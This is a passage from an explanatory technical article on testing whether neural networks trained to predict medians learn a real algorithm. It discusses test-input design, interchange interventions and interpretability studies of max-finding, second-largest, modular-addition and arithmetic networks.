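- The best item's share of the attention shrinks. If its weight is 150 times that of every other item, it gets 91% of the total among 16 items but less than 4% among 4,096.
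- The differences between items become too small for the network to resolve. Some trained networks misjudged values by a few thousandths of their range, which hardly matters among 16 items but does among thousands.
- In networks that repeat the same step many times, small errors build up from one step to the next.

A network can also fail because the numbers lie outside its training range. A histogram, for example, fails when every element of the set is above its highest threshold. The three sets from 2019 avoid this problem because all their elements lie between 0 and 1.

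Imprecise weights are also unlikely to explain the output of 0.413. In the histogram network, the decoder has to switch from 1 to 0 when a count passes half the number of elements. For a set of 500 elements, if the switch is gradual and extends from 225 to 275, the network approximates the average of the middle 50 elements. If it extends from 0 to 500, the network computes the mean. In a set of 300 zeros and 200 ones, every count is 300, so an output of 0.413 requires a switch about as gradual as the one that computes the mean. A histogram network with such a decoder would no longer approximate the median. Slightly imprecise weights in a histogram network therefore can't explain the output, though the actual network may work quite differently.

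The length of training can also change the result. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tested language models on texts longer than those they were trained on. With weight decay, the models did best after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps, but one measure of accuracy still fell to almost half its maximum by the end. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, substantially reduced the problem. A test of one network at one point in training may therefore be weak evidence of what the architecture tends to learn.

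### When a success is misleading

Success on inputs larger than those used in training is stronger evidence than success on inputs of the size used in training, but it doesn't identify the procedure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined a standard network trained on the intermediate steps of insertion sort, applying its output stage after every step. After four steps, half of 64 test lists were already in the right order, whereas insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for each list, so the network had found another way to sort. This isn't necessarily a statistical shortcut, because a network that can compare all pairs of items at once doesn't have to insert them one by one.

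In general, no fixed input length is enough to tell different algorithms apart. Yang and colleagues studied programs in C-RASP, a simple language based on counting symbols, which closely matches what transformers can compute. They asked how long test strings must be to distinguish any two different programs up to a given size. They proved that no algorithm can calculate such a length for every program size, even if the programs have only two layers of counting. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, the length can be calculated, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

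Telling two simple rules apart can require a very long string. For example, one rule might accept a string if it contains at most 1,000 more a's than b's, while another accepts every string. They agree on all strings of up to 1,000 symbols and first differ on a string of 1,001 a's. Adding a digit to the limit makes the first rule only slightly longer to write down, but makes the shortest string that distinguishes the rules about ten times longer.

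A proof can cover input sizes beyond those tested. Mohsenvand trained networks to work out family relations, such as whether one person is another's ancestor, from a list of statements. Each trained network amounted to a finite table, so two finite calculations could check whether it would be right at every size. These checks proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task would be, provided that the statements contain no cycles and that the language model supplying the inputs has read the statements correctly. The median networks take real numbers and have no such table, so this method does not apply to them directly.

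### How to choose test inputs

For a network trained on medians, the following steps would make a test more informative:

1. List the candidate rules first, including estimates that suit the training distribution, and calculate their answers for each proposed set.
2. Include some unusual sets on which all the rules agree, such as 500 copies of 0.7 if the counting rule is not a candidate. The network's errors on them indicate how far apart the rules' answers must be on the other sets.
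3. Keep the number of elements and the range of their values the same as in training, and change only how the values are distributed. A failure then can't result from a new size or range.
4. Test several networks with different random seeds and different lengths of training, and report each result separately as well as the average.

A series of sets is more informative than one. An experimenter could start with 500 zeros and replace a single zero with a 1 at each step. The exact median stays at 0 up to 250 ones and then jumps to 1. The average of the middle 50 elements stays at 0 up to 225 ones and then rises to 1 at 275. The mean and the counting rule rise in a straight line throughout. The 2019 test covered only two sets in this series, those with 200 and 500 ones. Repeating the series with 0.4 in place of 0 would separate the mean, which would start at 0.4, from the counting rule, which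 would still start at 0.

If a network passes all these tests, a program can search for its worst errors by starting from many sets and repeatedly changing their elements in whatever direction increases the error. Such a search can't prove that a network is accurate everywhere, but it can find failures that a person with a fixed list of rules would not think to look for. Training on many distributions would make the search more useful, because the network would already handle most of the obvious cases.

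## What the network's internal workings can show

Correct outputs don't show which steps produced them, so researchers also study a network's weights and its activations, which are the values its neurons take on a given input. They can change some activations and see how this affects the output. They have done this for networks that find the maximum, the second-largest number or a modular sum, but apparently not yet for a Deep Sets network trained to predict medians.

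### How an intervention test works

An intervention test starts with a candidate procedure. Suppose a network outputs the maximum of four numbers, and someone proposes that it computes P, the larger of the first two numbers, and Q, the larger of the last two, and then outputs the larger of P and Q. The proposal must also specify which neurons carry P.

The experimenter runs the network on (3, 9, 5, 7), where P is 9 and Q is 7, and on (2, 4, 8, 6), where P is 4. They then repeat the first run but overwrite the P neurons with their values from the second run. If the proposal is right, the output should be the larger of 4 and 7, which is 7.

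An output of 7 would be good evidence because it is not the maximum of either input. If the output stays at 9, those neurons don't carry P, or other neurons carry a copy of it. If the output is 8, the neurons may hold the maximum of the first three numbers instead, which is 8 in the second run. With the input (3, 4, 5, 7) instead, replacing P with any number below 7 should leave the output at 7, so an unchanged output would be little evidence for or against the tournament.

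Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these tests in which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts.

A network can represent a variable across several neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two ReLU units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where each input is 0 or 1. A zero from one unit isn't enough to tell whether the inputs match, but the two units' outputs are equal exactly when the inputs match. The variable "the inputs match" therefore corresponds to a comparison of the two neurons.

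### A transformer that outputs the maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one self-attention layer and 8,320 weights, and they differed only in their random seeds. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

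The networks' self-attention first gives each number a weight about 3.4 times that of the next lower whole number. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its weight. For (10, 11, 12, 13), the 13 gets 71% of the attention and the 12 gets 21%, so 13 has the highest score. The formula (1/a) log Σ exp(ax), which approximates the maximum with one latent coordinate, uses the same exponential weighting.

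Gross and colleagues found this by breaking the weights into simpler patterns. In the table of attention scores, one pattern, in which a number's score depends only on its size, was about 620 times stronger than the next. When they deleted the part of the attention that depends on a number's position, the average accuracy hardly changed (99.93%). Copying was reliable for numbers above about 6, and only about one input in 7,000 has no number above 6.

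The account also predicts the result of an interchange intervention. If an experimenter runs a network on (5, 20, 40, 60) but overwrites its attention weights with those from a run on (60, 40, 20, 5), nearly all the attention goes to the first position. The network should then output 5, the smallest number.

Gross and colleagues measured how much their account explained by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Because attention takes a weighted average, they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that used the whole account needed only about 2²¹ operations, but the best one they list guaranteed an accuracy of just 70%, and some guaranteed almost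 nothing.

The bounds are weak because the account leaves out many small terms. These terms mostly cancel when the network runs, but Gross and colleagues had no explanation for this, so their proofs had to assume the worst combination of terms. They also found no shorter way to check the copying step than multiplying out the matrices. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were better for networks whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely.

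Attention that depends only on a number's size can't find a median. The median of {1, 2, 9} is 2, and the median of {2, 9, 10} is 9. But 2 and 9 get attention in the same ratio in both sets, so the network can't give more attention to 2 in the first set and to 9 in the second.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

The closest cases to the median come from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a list of three, that number is the median.

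The networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden ReLU neurons after each. At the end, they give every position a score and select the position with the highest score. The table shows the three networks that ARC describes in detail, with their accuracy on numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. ARC also used what it learned to build better versions by hand.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version | How well ARC understands the network |
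|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | fully |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less fully |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | partly |

The hand-built network for two numbers has two hidden neurons. After the network processes x₀ and x₁, these neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). For (3, 5), these values are 2 and 0, which give the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2. The network therefore outputs the first position, which holds the 3.

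The trained network makes nearly the same comparison. It goes wrong only when two numbers of the same sign differ by less than about 0.05%. It has no constant terms, so multiplying both inputs by 10 multiplies both scores by 10 and leaves the answer unchanged. We can therefore state which inputs it handles without mentioning the training distribution.

By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let us estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing random inputs. For the network with 10 weights, a few operations gave the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, whereas testing would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

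ARC also measures, in bits, how much an explanation relies on unexplained coincidences. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because it would be true half the time by chance. The explanation of the smallest network totals about 40 bits, 22 of which come from two pairs of coefficients that happen to be almost equal. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select the network.

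In the network with 432 weights, ARC identified what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. Two of them, A and B, have a sum equal to the largest number so far. At each step, A is set to the previous sum, and B is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. For the inputs 4, 9 and 7, (A, B) is (0, 4), then (4, 5), then (9, 0), so the sums are 4, 9 and 9.

The other three neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that may leave out one recent number. Such maxima help find the second-largest number. For (4, 9, 7), the maximum is 9 unless the 9 is left out, in which case it is 7, the second-largest. ARC's hand-built version uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these maxima.

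Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't analyze them this way. ARC also couldn't account for the errors in its approximations, so it has no estimate of this network's accuracy that matches random testing. The trick with maxima doesn't extend to medians of large sets either. The median of 501 numbers is the smallest maximum you can get by leaving out 250 of them, but there are about 10¹⁴⁹ ways to choose those 250.

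Sorting leads to the median more directly. In an informal note, Qi and Zhong describe a transformer that sorts a list by writing out one number at a time. At each step, its attention excludes every number that is not larger than the last one written, and the network writes the smallest of the rest. With 501 different numbers, the 251st output would be the median. The procedure fails when numbers repeat, because after the first 3 in {3, 3, 8} it would skip to 8.

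### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on modular addition with a modulus of 59. Some of the networks added angles on a circle, the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others used a different method, the Pizza.

Both methods start by placing each number on a circle. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two points. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the points are at 270° and 150°, and their midpoint is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 on the clock. The pairs 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 also add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the region nearest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

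The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3. The first pair should give 2 and the second 0, but the midpoint can't distinguish them. In the formulas for the score of an answer c, this appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

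The factor is 1 when a = b and 0 when a and b are opposite. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite. A network can also combine several circles so that pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change to each number's encoding affects the score of an answer. It is close to 100% for the Pizza, which treats the two encodings alike, and lower for the Clock, which multiplies them together. Distance irrelevance is higher when the score of the correct answer depends less on the difference a − b. It is usually below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock.

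| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| with constant attention weights | 99.4% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| with ordinary self-attention | 33.4% | 0.85 | Clock |

The researchers also deleted all but one circle from the networks' encodings. The Pizza network was then right on only 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences a − b, as its formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the one-circle Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. A formula can therefore fit much of a network's behaviour even when it describes the wrong procedure.

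The architecture influenced which method the networks learned. The Clock needs multiplication, which self-attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced constant attention weights with learned ones, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched later, and some seemed to combine both methods.

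Most of their networks used neither method in a clear form. By a strict measure, 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. It re-examined one of the Pizza networks and found neurons that respond to groups of roughly evenly spaced numbers, just as in a Clock network. For example, one group of neurons that responded strongly to a number a also responded strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. On this account, the two methods differ only in the details, but those details still matter for predicting errors, because only the Pizza has trouble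 with opposite numbers. Similarly, sorting and counting against thresholds both find the middle rank, but they fail on different sets.

### Partial rules in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The main analysis covered the smaller Llama model.

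They first located the parts of the model that do the arithmetic. They replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer on prompts the model normally gets right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

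Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond to features such as the first number being even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

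To test this account, they switched off all the neurons of one type. On prompts to which that type's rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. They also switched off neurons whose rules should apply to each prompt, which reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

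The rules are not fully reliable, because a neuron that usually responds when the first number is even may stay inactive for a particular prompt. Wrong answers had slightly more matching neurons on average than correct ones, so a shortage of these neurons does not explain the model's errors. But when the model was wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost.

A network that combines partial rules may still be running an algorithm. In modular addition, each frequency only narrows down the answer, but together the frequencies work for every pair of numbers. The language model's rules differ in that they don't cover every case.

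Other studies have found more systematic methods. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit position. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that language models fine-tuned on arithmetic represent numbers with waves, as the modular addition networks do. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but argue that waves are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark went further in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025).

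Differences between the models and tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and they note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Their prompts also required the answer in one step, so the results don't show how newer models calculate when they write out their working.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

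All these tests need a map from the network's activations to the variables of a procedure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for its task. A successful intervention test is then almost no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

The tournament example shows how this can happen. Suppose some layer of a network simply stores its four inputs a, b, c and d, and later layers find the maximum without ever comparing a with b separately. An experimenter can still describe a and b by two new variables:

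P = max(a, b) and D = a − b.

No information is lost, since P and D determine a and b. For (3, 9, 5, 7), P is 9 and D is −6. Changing P to 4 and translating back gives a = −2 and b = 4, so the rest of the network receives (−2, 4, 5, 7) and outputs 7, as the tournament predicts. The test would succeed for every such input. But the map, not the network, computed the maximum of a and b. A map restricted to weighted sums could not have computed it.

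The theorem generalises this trick under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer can take values that lead to any given output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map recover the input from the activations and compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. The third ensures that, after an intervention, some activations produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the map can pick those.

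Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One test used Pythia language models and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the person who receives it, and the proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Another test used a smaller network whose task is to check whether two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. Flexible maps reached over 80% before the network was trained, compared with about 50% for guessing.

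One natural response is to restrict the maps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match became more accurate during training, roughly as the language model learned the task. But they could not justify this restriction in general, because networks encode some information non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

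Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained different names from those in its training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also connect the problem to generalisation and prediction, and note that philosophers met a similar difficulty decades ago. "Triviality arguments" convinced many that a system does not run a program merely because its physical states can be mapped to the program's states.

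The objection affects some of the evidence less than the rest. Zhong and colleagues derived a formula for the Pizza algorithm rather than training a flexible map to find it. The formula predicted that the network would make errors on nearly opposite numbers, and they then observed those errors. ARC's explanation of its smallest network comes directly from 10 weights. ARC's method of counting coincidences also discourages explanations with many adjustable parts, because every part that has to take a particular value adds to the count.

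### What to look for in a network trained on medians

No published study appears to have examined the inside of a Deep Sets network trained on medians. Wagstaff and colleagues based their conclusion on errors and outputs, and *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* reports only the training errors of its median networks. Shreshtth and colleagues describe a Deep Sets encoder as learning "generalized moments" in place of fixed powers, but this is an interpretation of the architecture, not a finding about particular weights. In *Interpretable Set Functions*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) designed networks for sets that are easier to understand. These networks were about as accurate as Deep Sets, but they don't reveal what an ordinary Deep Sets network learns.

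The encoder of a median network should be easy to inspect. The 2019 networks had more than a million weights, far more than the network ARC could only partly explain, but their encoder φ takes a single number as input, so an experimenter can plot each of its N output coordinates as a curve. The table shows what the main candidates would look like for inputs between 0 and 1.

| What the latent sum contains | Shape of the curves | Where the curves change |
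|---|---|---|
| the total | straight lines | equally everywhere |
| counts at thresholds near the centre | steps | between about 0.4 and 0.6 |
| counts at evenly spaced thresholds | steps | throughout the range |
| power sums | smooth bends | for high powers, almost only near 1 |

The curves may not show these shapes directly, because training can mix the coordinates. For example, the encoder can output the sum and the difference of two counts, and the decoder can undo the mixing in its first layer. An experimenter should therefore also look at weighted sums of the curves. Restricting the map to weighted sums is justified here because the decoder's first layer also computes weighted sums of the latent coordinates. If the network uses only the total, all the curves are straight lines, whereas 100 separate thresholds produce 100 independent shapes.

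The positions of the thresholds should also reflect the training data. Of the three distributions that Bartunov and colleagues used, two have a median of 0.5 and the Gamma has a median of about 0.05. If a Deep Sets network adapted its thresholds to these distributions, the thresholds should cluster near 0.5 and 0.05. Evenly spaced thresholds would suggest a more general method.

An intervention could then test how the decoder uses the sum. Suppose one direction in the latent space encodes the number of elements above 0.5, and the experimenter increases this count by 10 for a set of 500 while leaving the other directions unchanged. A decoder that relies on this count alone would raise its output by 0.02, while one that uses only the total would not change its output. A histogram decoder with 100 evenly spaced thresholds would change its output by at most 0.01, and only if the count was close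 to half the set. The increase in the count has to be small, because a large one could produce a sum that no real set has.

Some findings about φ would be decisive without a test of the decoder. If all the curves were flat between 0.8 and 1, every set of 500 numbers in that range would have the same latent sum and get the same output, so the network would be wrong by at least 0.1 on some of them. Evenly spaced thresholds would be weaker evidence, because a decoder could still add up the counts and compute little more than the mean.
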